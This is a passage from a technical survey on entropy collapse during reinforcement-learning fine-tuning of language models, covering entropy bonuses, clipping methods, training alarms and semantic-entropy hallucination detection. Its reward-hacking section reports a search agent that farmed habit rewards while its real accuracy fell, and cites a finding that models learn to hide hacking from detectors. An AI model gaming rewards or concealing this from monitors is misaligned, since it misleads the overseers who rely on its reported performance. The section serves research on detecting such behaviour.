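The average is small because much larger opposing effects nearly cancel. At the first training step, the mean covariance over all tokens was 0.003. The top half of tokens averaged 0.152, which implies about −0.146 for the bottom half, and the top 0.02 per cent averaged 5.65. A small surplus of entropy-lowering updates is enough to cause a collapse when repeated over hundreds of steps. Xu and colleagues added up the estimated entropy changes token by token and found that the total was strongly negative during the first 50 steps and near zero afterwards.

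Two direct tests of the covariance rule seem to conflict. Hao and colleagues measured entropy changes at individual tokens in three models and found that the estimate from Cui and colleagues had a correlation of at most 0.05 with those changes. Hao and colleagues' own formula, which also accounts for clipping and the entropy in each context, reached about 0.4. But in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) found that covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals between saved checkpoints and explained 94 per cent of the variance in its size.

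Yu and colleagues tested the formula with the actual logit changes between checkpoints, so their result supports the first-order mathematics but is little evidence of what caused those changes. Hao and colleagues instead tested a practical shortcut, which compares each token's log-probability and advantage with averages over the batch rather than with the alternatives in its own context. The covariance rule is therefore a sound explanation of why entropy falls, but the shortcut is a poor way to identify which tokens are responsible.

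### A curve that links entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues also measured how fast entropy collapses. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73 per cent of the entropy loss and 76 per cent of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800 the figures were 94 and 93 per cent, so both entropy and accuracy changed little in the last two thirds of training.

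When they plotted validation accuracy R against entropy H, the points for each model lay close to a curve:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

with a and b fitted to the model and its training data. Plotted against exp(H), the curve is a straight line. At zero entropy exp(H) equals 1, and accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a. Suppose a is 80 and b is 140, in percentage points. Accuracy is then about 37 per cent at 0.25 nats and 56 per cent at 0.05 nats, with a ceiling of 60. Once entropy has fallen to 0.05 nats, further training of the same kind can add only four points.

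The curve also gave good forecasts when Cui and colleagues fitted it to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and predicted the next 200. The root mean square error over all predicted steps was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. For final accuracy, it was 0.5 and 1.9 points. These errors are small, but most of the change in such runs comes early, which leaves a fairly flat stretch to predict. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, but different training data changed it. Both coefficients varied smoothly with model size.

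*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) offers some theoretical support by deriving a relation of the same form, but its approximations suit a policy already close to its final state.

Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy trades entropy for reward, and that training must stall when the entropy runs out. They do not call the curve universal, because other groups had seen different patterns with other starting models or with training data that the policy did not generate. When they raised entropy with their own methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, they found no relationship between the resulting entropy and performance. The curve therefore describes runs in which nobody intervenes on entropy, and it does not establish that lower entropy causes higher accuracy.

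### Higher accuracy without lower entropy

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, more directly tested the idea that models trade entropy for accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In one run, they used an adaptive entropy bonus to hold entropy near its level before training. Entropy dipped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, kept rising and overtook accuracy in the run without the bonus, where entropy collapsed and accuracy soon levelled off.

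Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4 per cent before training to 45.4 per cent with the bonus and 45.0 per cent without it. Final entropy was 0.309 nats with the bonus and 0.018 without, so the bonus prevented the collapse without reducing accuracy on these benchmarks. But the model trained with the bonus did worse on LiveCodeBench, a programming test outside the training domain, scoring 6.3 per cent compared with 12.4 per cent for the model trained without it.

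Jin and colleagues also computed rank correlations between entropy and scores on each benchmark. For average accuracy over 64 attempts, the correlations ranged from −0.89 on LiveCodeBench to 0.63 on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, and lay between −0.15 and 0.42 on the mathematics benchmarks. They should all be strongly negative if gaining accuracy always required losing entropy. Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct, correlated positively with entropy on all five mathematics benchmarks, with correlations of up to 0.59.

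A selection of their training runs shows how loosely entropy and average accuracy are connected:

| Training run | Final entropy (nats) | Mean accuracy, mathematics | Pass@64, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded tokens only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Looser lower clipping bound | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
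| Entropy held near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Higher upper clipping bound | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Penalised tokens only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Final entropy differs by a factor of 60 between the top and bottom rows, while mean accuracy differs by less than half a point. Pass@64 is lowest in the runs with the least entropy and changes little above about 0.1 nats. The comparison is somewhat inexact because the scores come from the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2025 and the entropy figures come from the end of training. Even so, very low entropy seems to make a model stop solving some of the problems that it could solve only occasionally, which barely changes its average accuracy over attempts.

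### What speeds up the collapse

One cause is clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that ignores a token once its probability moves outside a set range, usually 0.8 to 1.2 times its value when the model generated the batch. A token at 0.01 can therefore rise only to about 0.012 before it stops contributing, whereas a token at 0.9 can never reach the upper bound, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. The upper bound mainly limits increases in the probability of rare, rewarded tokens, which are the increases that raise entropy. In the table, raising that bound to 1.28, a change known as Clip-Higher, left final entropy at 0.539 nats instead of 0.018.

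The lower bound has the opposite effect because it keeps rare tokens in wrong responses from losing too much probability. When Jin and colleagues loosened it from 0.8 to 0.72, entropy fell slightly further, and when they tightened it to 0.88, entropy ended at 0.047 nats. Numerical precision can unintentionally shift both bounds. Petrenko and colleagues prove that rounding log-probabilities to BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, biases the measured ratio upwards. Rare rewarded tokens then reach the upper bound too early and penalised tokens reach the lower bound too late. Both errors tend to lower entropy.

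Repeated updates on one batch are another cause. Developers often split a batch of responses into parts and update the model after each, so the later updates use responses from a slightly outdated policy. Final entropy was 0.118 nats with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Mean accuracy in mathematics rose by less than a point, and pass@64 fell from 74.4 to 71.3 per cent. But repeated updates amplify an existing trend. Entropy was already rising with the higher upper bound, and more updates made it rise faster. Xu and colleagues saw nearly the same collapse with one update per batch as with eight, although they used a higher learning rate for the single update.

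Narrow training data had a similar effect. Jin and colleagues trained models on subsets of 616 to 10,001 problems, chosen either at random or from a few clusters of similar problems. Entropy ended at 0.118 nats with the full set and at 0.024 with the 616 clustered problems. The model trained on those 616 problems averaged 45.1 per cent in mathematics, a point higher than the model trained on the full set, but its pass@64 was almost five points lower. The evidence that diversity matters independently of size is weaker. At equal size, clustered problems gave lower entropy than random ones in four of five comparisons, often by a small margin.

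Jin and colleagues regard tokens with positive advantage as the main cause of entropy loss. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantage produced the lowest entropy in the table, and training only on those with zero or negative advantage produced the highest. Hao and colleagues found the same contrast. In their account, rewarding a likely token or penalising an unlikely one lowers entropy, while rewarding an unlikely token or penalising a likely one raises it. Because a policy mostly samples likely tokens, rewards tend to lower entropy and penalties tend to raise it, though the sign of the advantage is only a rough guide.

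### Is entropy the price of accuracy?

Part of the fall is simple arithmetic. Yu and colleagues write the average token entropy for a prompt as

H = p₊H₊ + p₋H₋,

where p₊ and p₋ are the shares of correct and wrong responses, and H₊ and H₋ are their average token entropies. Suppose correct responses average 0.2 nats and wrong ones 0.4. If accuracy rises from 30 to 80 per cent, overall entropy drops from 0.34 to 0.24 nats, even if neither kind of response becomes any more uniform. In this case the model has given up nothing except mistakes.

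Wrong responses seem to have higher entropy than right ones. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters under six RLVR methods, and wrong responses had higher average token entropy in all 12 final models. Hard questions could explain this gap if they produce both more errors and more entropy, so the researchers also compared right and wrong responses to the same questions. The difference remained in all 12 models and was statistically clear in 10. This comparison covered only the 40 to 57 questions per model that had enough responses of both kinds.

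The same experiments give little evidence that accuracy depends on how much entropy a policy has lost. No ranking of the methods by accuracy matched their ranking by entropy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36 to 71 per cent. Other methods reached similar or better accuracy with more entropy left. Yu and colleagues ran each method once, on a single model family, so small differences between methods mean little.

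*Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports experiments on two Qwen models in which entropy and accuracy did not always move together. Changing the weights on rewarded responses raised both, while changing the weights on penalised responses lowered entropy but still raised accuracy. An ordinary entropy bonus raised entropy without a matching gain in accuracy. The effect on accuracy thus depended on which uncertainty the training added or removed. The link may be even weaker outside mathematics. *PaperGuide* (2026), a study of agents that use tools to read scientific papers, reports that the assumed correlation between entropy and performance did not hold for its task, partly because the tools' varying outputs add uncertainty.

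The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that an early collapse in entropy limits what a model can learn later. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 400,000 samples. Under plain GRPO, the average score on AIME 2025 was 9.9 per cent after the first 100,000 samples and 9.4 per cent at the end. When they discarded some responses before each update to make entropy decline gradually, the score rose from 13.1 to 16.2 per cent. Discarding responses also changes what the model learns from, so the result does not isolate the effect of entropy.

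Petrenko and colleagues argue that entropy throughout training matters more than its final value. Across their checkpoints, the entropy accumulated over training correlated with test accuracy. Some of this correlation arises simply because both tend to grow with the number of steps. Their comparison between algorithms is more informative. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps, algorithms whose entropy collapsed early did significantly worse than those that kept it steady. Differences in entropy that appeared only in the last steps hardly affected performance.

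These results fit the view that entropy falls as a side effect of rising accuracy better than the view that the model trades entropy for accuracy. In runs without intervention on entropy, entropy falls as accuracy rises because the same updates remove errors and concentrate probability on answers that were already likely. Entropy matters for learning mainly while there are still better responses to find.

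The concentration also affects correct answers. Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by strategy and computed an effective number of strategies, just as for options. Every trained model they could assess kept between 84 and 99.9 per cent of its base model's effective number. GTPO kept the fewest at both model sizes and also had the lowest pass@64. Across methods, models that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, but with five or six models at each size this is only suggestive.

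Reinforcement learning still leaves some probability on wrong answers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studies small models that learn to solve puzzles by choosing a move. In a 50-million-parameter model, reinforcement learning cut the entropy over moves from 1.370 to 0.705, while the token entropy of the model's written reasoning declined only modestly. Averaging entropy over tokens would therefore have largely missed the change in how the model chose moves. On one hard puzzle, a previously improbable move became the model's top choice, while a competing wrong move kept a substantial share of the probability.

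## Keeping entropy up and monitoring it during training

An early collapse in entropy can stop a model from learning more, so developers try to slow the fall and watch the entropy curve for signs that they should intervene. A simple entropy bonus works poorly on language models, and methods that act on selected tokens have done better. Entropy is useful as a warning sign only alongside other measurements, because healthy and failing runs can produce the same curve.

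### The entropy bonus

The oldest remedy adds entropy to the quantity that training maximises:

average reward + α · H(π),

where the coefficient α sets how much reward a nat of entropy is worth. Cui and colleagues trace the concern with falling entropy to work by Williams and Peng in 1991. Later "maximum-entropy" methods built the bonus into the objective of reinforcement learning. The bonus does not describe where a policy should end up, since, as Petrenko and colleagues note, a finite decision problem always has a deterministic optimal policy. It is there to keep the policy trying alternatives along the way.

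Differentiating H gives the push that the bonus exerts on the logit of each token a:

−α p(a) [ln p(a) + H].

The bonus pushes up tokens with a probability below exp(−H) and pushes down the rest. Wang and colleagues derived the same threshold for single updates. For the distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the pushes are −0.31α, +0.16α and +0.15α. They don't depend on which token is correct, so the bonus pushes up good and bad alternatives alike.

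When the vocabulary is large, a policy can get much of the entropy bonus by producing noise, because the bonus does not depend on which tokens gain probability. Suppose a model is certain of the next token, and training spreads 1 per cent of the probability evenly over 10,000 unsuitable tokens. Entropy rises from zero to about 0.15 nats, which is more than half of the 0.25 nats at which Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training. But if this happens at every position, a response of 200 tokens has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one unsuitable token.

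Cui and colleagues tested four fixed coefficients for the entropy bonus. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady, but the model did no better than the other baselines. A KL penalty toward the reference model also stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy.

Verma had the same trouble with a search agent, a four-billion-parameter model that answers questions by querying Wikipedia. A large entropy bonus turned its output into incoherent noise, and a smaller one made entropy explode more slowly, after a temporary peak in accuracy. Verma attributes this to the bonus staying constant while the pressure toward collapse varies during training. GRPO adds to the problem because when all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, their advantages are zero, so the reward contributes nothing to the update while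 the bonus still pushes entropy up.

### Adjusting the coefficient during training

The run in which Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting level used an adaptive coefficient, following a rule that He and colleagues had proposed in 2025. The developer chooses a minimum entropy δ and a step size s. At training step k, the coefficient is

α_k = c_k if H_k < δ, and 0 otherwise.

The stored value c then goes up by s if entropy was below δ and down by s otherwise. With δ at 0.30, s at 0.001 and c at 0.004, entropies of 0.28, 0.29 and 0.31 on successive steps would produce coefficients of 0.004, 0.005 and 0. The bonus grows while entropy stays below δ and switches off once entropy recovers. Because the bonus takes time to grow, entropy can dip first, as it did in this run.

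To set δ, Jin and colleagues measured the model's entropy on 1,000 training prompts before training began. The resulting model did better on AIME 2024 than the one without a bonus. With this rule, developers don't have to guess a coefficient, but they still have to choose an entropy level. The starting level is convenient but not necessarily the best, and Cui and colleagues call the optimal value an open question.

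### Clip-Higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Other methods change which tokens an update can affect. Clip-Higher, from a 2025 training recipe called DAPO, raises the upper clipping bound to 1.28.

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which Cui and colleagues introduced, start by computing a score for every token in the batch:

(ln p − batch mean of ln p) × (A − batch mean of A),

where p is the token's probability and A its advantage. Averaged over the batch, this product is the covariance that drives entropy down.

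Clip-Cov then randomly selects tokens that score between 1 and 5, totalling 0.02 per cent of the batch, and removes them from the update. KL-Cov keeps all tokens in the update but applies a KL penalty to those with the highest scores, which discourages the model from moving away from the policy that generated the batch. The penalty applies to the top 0.2 per cent of tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model.

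Cui and colleagues describe the targeted tokens as likely ones with high advantages, but at low entropy their formula mostly selects other tokens. It multiplies a token's advantage by the difference between its log-probability and the batch mean. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so if the mean is −0.3, even a certain token is only 0.3 above it. That token would need an advantage of about 3.3 to score 1, and the largest possible in a group of eight responses is about 2.6. High scores must therefore come mainly from rare tokens in wrong responses, where both factors are negative. Reducing the probability of these tokens further would lower entropy. On this reading, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov limit how much training penalizes rare tokens, whereas Clip-Higher lets their probabilities rise more when they are rewarded.

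All three methods raised average accuracy over plain GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks, and the gains were larger for the larger model:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Qwen2.5-32B, average | 32B on AIME 2024 | 32B on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 |

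The two-point gains at 7B are uncertain because the published averages differ from the plain means of the seven scores by up to 1.3 points. The plain means would put Clip-Cov ahead of KL-Cov at that size. At 32B, the advantage over GRPO is clear with either average. Clip-Higher achieved most of KL-Cov's gain on AIME 2024 but lost seven points on MATH-500. Cui and colleagues also found it less stable, with accuracy levelling off and then declining later in training. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as plain GRPO's plateau, with a steadier curve than Clip-Cov's.

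Verma found that Clip-Higher alone delayed the search agent's entropy collapse but did not prevent it. In a run that combined Clip-Higher with Clip-Cov, entropy did not collapse, drifting from about 0.73 to 0.64 nats. Clip-Cov may be only part of the reason, because that run also used a different reward, and entropy also did not collapse in a comparison without Clip-Cov, although accuracy fluctuated. The agent's best published accuracy on TriviaQA was 66.7 per cent on about 36 questions, and a later test on 500 questions gave 44.0 per cent.

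### Entropy terms in preference tuning

Preference tuning already contains an entropy bonus, because the KL penalty equals such a bonus plus a term that favours whatever the reference model made likely. H-DPO, a variant of DPO that Omura, Fujita and Kataoka proposed in 2024, gives the entropy part a weight of its own, written here as τ:

average reward + β [ τ H(π) + Σ π ln π_ref ].

The best policy is then

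π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/τ) · exp[ r(y)/(τβ) ],

which is the ordinary optimum π* raised to the power 1/τ. The weight therefore acts like a sampling temperature applied to whole responses. In the earlier example with three responses, π* had probabilities of 0.923, 0.075 and 0.002 and an entropy of 0.28 nats. A τ of 2 changes the probabilities to 0.75, 0.21 and 0.04 and raises entropy to 0.67 nats, while a τ of 0.5 lowers it to 0.04. H-DPO's authors were mainly interested in values below 1, which sharpen the policy.

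A larger τ could undo typicality bias, but it would also weaken the preference for better answers. In the example of that bias, annotators' liking for familiar text raised the reference probabilities to the fifth power. Setting τ to 5 would bring the exponent back to 1, but it would also divide the influence of real differences in usefulness by five, because the entropy term scales down both preferences by the same factor.

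### Newer controls

Several methods from 2026 either steer entropy toward a target or directly reward variety. Petrenko and colleagues propose REPO, which modifies the advantages, and ADAPO, which adjusts the two clipping bounds separately. Both use a controller to maintain a chosen level of entropy. With these methods, training on slightly outdated responses worked almost as well as training on fresh ones, and the resulting models could still learn well when moved to a new environment. But correcting the rounding errors that distort clipping, without using either method, produced the best AppWorld results at the time, 79 per cent on the normal test and 71 per cent on the harder one. Checking numerical precision is therefore a good first step when a model's entropy is collapsing.

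Jin and colleagues instead adjust the weight of tokens with positive advantages during training, since they had identified these tokens as the main cause of entropy collapse. Their method kept performance competitive.

*Rewarding the Rare* (2026) describes a method that gives extra reward for unusual solution ideas. Entropy declined steadily under GRPO on Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models, but with the new reward it stayed higher and more stable, and in some settings it rose. Because the reward applies to ideas rather than tokens, spreading probability over unsuitable words does not earn it. A rise in entropy under this method is therefore better evidence of useful variety than a rise under a plain entropy bonus.

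### Alarms during a run

The first version of Verma's search agent had no entropy control, and its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps, equivalent to a drop from 1.21 to 1.07 effective options per token. The run didn't crash, and the reward could still look acceptable, but learning stalled, and more training would only have narrowed the policy further.

Verma estimates that warning signs typically appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks down, and recommends setting limits before a run starts. For entropy, Verma suggests intervening if it stays below 0.10 nats for about ten steps. Engineers should also watch the spread of rewards within each group, the KL divergence from the reference model, the size of the gradient, and the rate of badly formatted output. Tracking these together helps engineers diagnose problems. For example, if rewards stop differing because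 every response passes or every response fails, the remedy is to change the difficulty of the problems, and raising entropy will not help much.

Behaviour can also give early warning. In four later runs of the agent, the number of search steps per question became erratic about 15 training steps before the reward fell. Verma treats a rise to 1.5 times the usual number as a reason to save a checkpoint and intervene. These limits come from one practitioner's experience with a few models, so they are starting points for other projects.

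### Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint

Falling entropy alone is a poor reason to intervene in training. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a rule that requires both falling entropy and a stalled reward. They trained a nine-billion-parameter research agent that can take up to 75 turns with search tools and images. After the first five steps, generating the responses for one training step took 25 minutes on average, so continuing a stalled run would waste a lot of time.

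Their rule compares moving averages of entropy, H̄, and of the outcome score, ā, at step u with the values w steps earlier. It detects a collapse when

H̄(u − w) − H̄(u) ≥ δ_H and |ā(u) − ā(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

hold for several consecutive checks. Suppose δ_H is 0.10 and δ_a is 0.02. If entropy falls from 0.40 to 0.25 while the score moves from 0.42 to 0.43, both conditions hold. If the score rises to 0.50 instead, the rule does nothing, because the policy is still learning. The score is a judge model's rating of the final answer, without the bonuses and penalties for behaviour that the training reward includes.

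When the rule is triggered, training returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse, restoring both the model and the optimizer state. It then raises the entropy coefficient to 0.005 and cuts the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Tai and colleagues prefer this to a permanent entropy bonus because a policy early in training already explores a good deal, and more pressure to explore could stop it from exploiting what it has just learned.

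They resumed one run from step 20. Entropy eventually recovered, and by step 25 the resumed run had a higher validation score than the original run. The only evidence is this one rescue, which changed the learning rate and the bonus together. Scores also depend on how many tool turns are allowed in testing. On BrowseComp-V³, a test of browsing with images, the final model scored 42.3 per cent with up to 75 turns and 35.7 per cent with up to 50.

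The rule could also miss the usual collapse in RLVR, because rules of this kind suit runs in which entropy falls late. In Cui and colleagues' runs, most of the entropy disappeared while accuracy was still rising fast. By the time accuracy levels off in such a run, entropy may be too low to fall much further, so the first condition would fail.

### A check before reinforcement learning

Aphale and Liu (2026) propose a check to run before any reinforcement learning in their ICML workshop paper, *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. Developers usually start RLVR from the fine-tuned checkpoint with the highest accuracy, but they argue that this can be the worst choice if long fine-tuning has used up the model's entropy.

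The argument rests on how often a group of responses gives GRPO anything to learn from. If each response is correct with probability p, the expected variance of the 0-or-1 rewards within a group of g responses is

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g.

If each response is correct with independent probability p, all g responses in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^g. For a group of eight, this probability is one half when p is about 0.083. Below that accuracy, most groups have no variation in reward and produce no gradient. When p is 0.02, every response fails in about 85 per cent of groups. Doubling the group size only halves the threshold, to about 0.042.

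To test this, Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data, or epochs. They then trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps and repeated the whole experiment with three random seeds. The last two columns below come from separate evaluations, so their levels are not comparable with each other:

| Epochs | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 after GRPO |
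|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The checkpoint with the highest initial accuracy did worst after reinforcement learning. With one random seed, its pass@1 fell to 2 per cent by step 200. Neither a KL penalty nor label smoothing, which trains a model toward slightly less certain targets, fixed the problem.

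Aphale and Liu derive two tests from these results. The first rejects a checkpoint if its entropy is below 0.18 nats. The second stops a run if entropy drops by more than half between steps 10 and 150, which would save 62.5 per cent of the planned steps.

The warning against choosing checkpoints by accuracy alone is better supported than the cutoff of 0.18 nats. Four of the five checkpoints have an average entropy below that cutoff, including the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, which ended with the best pass@10. Yet according to the conference slides, the procedure selected that checkpoint. In one seed, the 3.8-epoch checkpoint passed both tests, starting at 0.192 nats and losing only 28 per cent of its entropy by step 150, but it still performed poorly.

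Across the 15 runs, peak pass@10 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with initial entropy and −0.75 with initial pass@1. Entropy was therefore no stronger a predictor than pass@1, provided developers knew that a higher initial pass@1 tended to go with a lower peak pass@10. Both initial measures changed with the length of fine-tuning, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of entropy.

A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, behaved differently. Its checkpoints all started with a pass@1 of at least 35 per cent, far above the critical level, and all improved slightly under GRPO. The checkpoint with the lowest starting entropy, 0.185 nats, reached a peak pass@10 of 88.8 per cent, compared with 86.1 per cent for the one that started at 0.399 nats. Low entropy did no visible harm when most groups still contained both right and wrong answers.

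### Why no threshold carries over

The 0.18 and 0.10 nats in these two proposals refer to different quantities. Aphale and Liu measure the entropy of the first token after the prompt, without generating a response. During training, they monitor the lowest value among five problems, which was already 0.078 nats at step 10 for their healthiest checkpoint. Verma's limit applies to an average over generated tokens.

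Even with a single definition of entropy, the right level depends on the model and the task. Verma recorded entropies of about 0.4 to 0.5 in one family of experiments and 2.6 to 3.8 in another, and warns against comparing them. A lower limit of 0.10 would have stopped the plain GRPO run of Jin and colleagues. That run nearly matched the one with the adaptive bonus on average accuracy in mathematics, but not on pass@64. Whether a fall in entropy counts as harmful therefore depends on whether developers care about typical accuracy or about problems that the model solves only occasionally.

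The adaptive coefficient doesn't need a universal threshold, because δ comes from the same model before training. The choice of prompts still matters. Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell more on prompts from the training domain than on prompts outside it, so a monitor that uses only training problems may overstate the change elsewhere.

### Healthy falls and harmful rises

Entropy may fall partly because the model is making fewer mistakes. To distinguish this from harmful narrowing, developers can check whether accuracy on held-out problems is still improving and whether the responses in each group still earn different rewards. If both are true, the fall is probably healthy. In Verma's example, accuracy on two question sets rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points while entropy drifted down. However, each set had only about 36 questions, so the gains amount to three more correct answers in one set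 and two in the other.

Rising entropy can mean that a policy has found new strategies or that its output is degenerating. In the runs with large bonuses, entropy rose while the text turned to noise. A policy can also maintain its entropy without making progress, as in the search-agent run without Clip-Cov. Reading a sample of responses or measuring the variety among correct answers would quickly distinguish these cases.

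Controlling entropy also makes the entropy curve less informative. If an adaptive bonus holds entropy at 0.30 nats, a flat line at 0.30 mainly shows that the controller works. The bonus coefficient is then a better signal, because if it keeps growing, the rest of the objective is pushing harder toward collapse. A normal entropy reading also doesn't guarantee that the uncertainty is in the right places, because the controller responds only to an average.

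### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its measured reward without doing the intended task better. There is little evidence that entropy curves reveal reward hacking, and direct tests of whether they can warn of it seem to be lacking.

The mathematics gives reason to doubt that entropy alone could distinguish reward hacking from real improvement. The covariance rule depends on which tokens are rewarded and how likely they already are, not on whether the reward is deserved. If a model discovers a rare trick that increases its reward, entropy will first rise as the trick gains probability and then fall as it takes over, and a rare but correct solution would produce the same curve.

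In one of Verma's runs, the search agent earned separate rewards for correct answers and for good habits, such as citing retrieved text. It learned to collect the rewards for habits. By step 1,000 the training score had climbed to about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8 per cent at step 500 to 19.9 per cent. Comparing the score with held-out accuracy exposed the problem. A rule triggered only by a stalled reward would have missed it, because the reward was still rising.

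Other internal measurements may be more promising. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work by Miao and colleagues, who found that the total magnitude of the activations in a model's final layer drops sharply when hacking occurs. According to the survey, this drop takes little compute to detect and is a reliable sign that the policy has begun to follow a high-scoring template regardless of the user's input.

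*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tries to predict hacking before a run begins. The researchers studied models that learn to write code and found that the initial rate of hacking did not determine when it became dominant. The onset varied considerably between training recipes and even between repeated runs of the same recipe. Their simulator learns from a handful of smaller runs and predicts a distribution of onset times for a new recipe. They used it to find orderings of the same training tasks that let models train for 96.6 per cent longer without hacking. They chose prediction partly because intervening during training encourages models to hide their hacking from the detector.

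## Whether entropy still tracks error after post-training

Post-training harms calibration more consistently than it harms ranking. Tuned models tend to give their answers too much probability, but in most published tests entropy still ranks wrong answers above right ones more often than chance. Entropy cannot flag an error when a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample, and estimates of how often tuning causes this vary widely.

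### Computing semantic entropy

Much of the evidence concerns semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's sampled answers are spread across different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues compute it in three steps in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

1. The model answers the same question ten times at temperature 1, with only the random seed changing. It also answers once at a temperature of 0.1, and the researchers grade this answer as right or wrong.
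2. A second language model groups the ten answers. Two answers belong together only if each entails the other in the context of the question, so that neither could be true without the other. The procedure takes the answers in order, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
3. The probabilities of the answers in each group add up to the group's probability, P. After rescaling so that the groups sum to 1, the semantic entropy is −Σ P ln P.

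If the model's probabilities are not available, each group's share of the samples can stand in for P. Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well.

One of their examples asks what the drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is KRAS G12C, a mutated form of a protein, but a model sometimes named G12D instead. Suppose ten samples came out as follows:

| Group | Samples | Share | −P ln P |
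|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C, in several wordings | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| KRAS, with no mutation named | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. The last answer forms its own group because "KRAS G12C" entails "KRAS" but not the reverse. A more lenient judge might put it in the first group, which would lower the entropy to 0.61. Farquhar and colleagues describe a real case of this problem, in which a model sometimes gave the full launch date of a television service and sometimes only the year. The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

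### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of five question sets and six models, using 400 test questions from each set. It had an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, computed from the probabilities of whole responses, reached 0.691. P(True), in which the model is shown its own sampled answers and asked whether the best one is true, reached 0.698. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

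All six models were chat or instruct versions, so their post-training had not destroyed the signal. But the experiment included no base models, so it cannot show how much of the signal post-training had removed.

The researchers also applied the method to 150 factual claims from biographies GPT-4 wrote about 21 people. They turned each claim into questions, sampled three new answers to each question and checked whether these agreed with the claim. Semantic entropy again had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true.

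Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random seed. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer every time, in which case its semantic entropy is zero.

### Cheaper substitutes

Generating ten samples in addition to the graded answer takes about eleven times as much generation as a single response, plus the entailment checks. Token entropy needs only one response, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. A system can use the average over the response or the highest value at any position. But token entropy also rises when only the wording is uncertain.

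Another option is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations (the internal values it computes while processing text) as input. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on the model's final activations to predict whether its answer would be right. The probe's average AUROC was 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

Kossen and colleagues proposed semantic entropy probes in 2024. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) describes them as linear probes that approximate semantic entropy from a single pass through the model. Developers derive the training targets from sampled answers, so they don't need an answer key. But even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would give a low score to an error the model repeats consistently.

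Liu describes a related method, semantic self-distillation, whose developers acknowledge this problem. Their single-pass predictor still outperformed the sampled scores it had learned from on four of seven models. Other detectors that use internal activations have reported AUROCs of 0.877 and 0.899, but users of a commercial service usually can't access those activations.

### Why pretraining produces calibration

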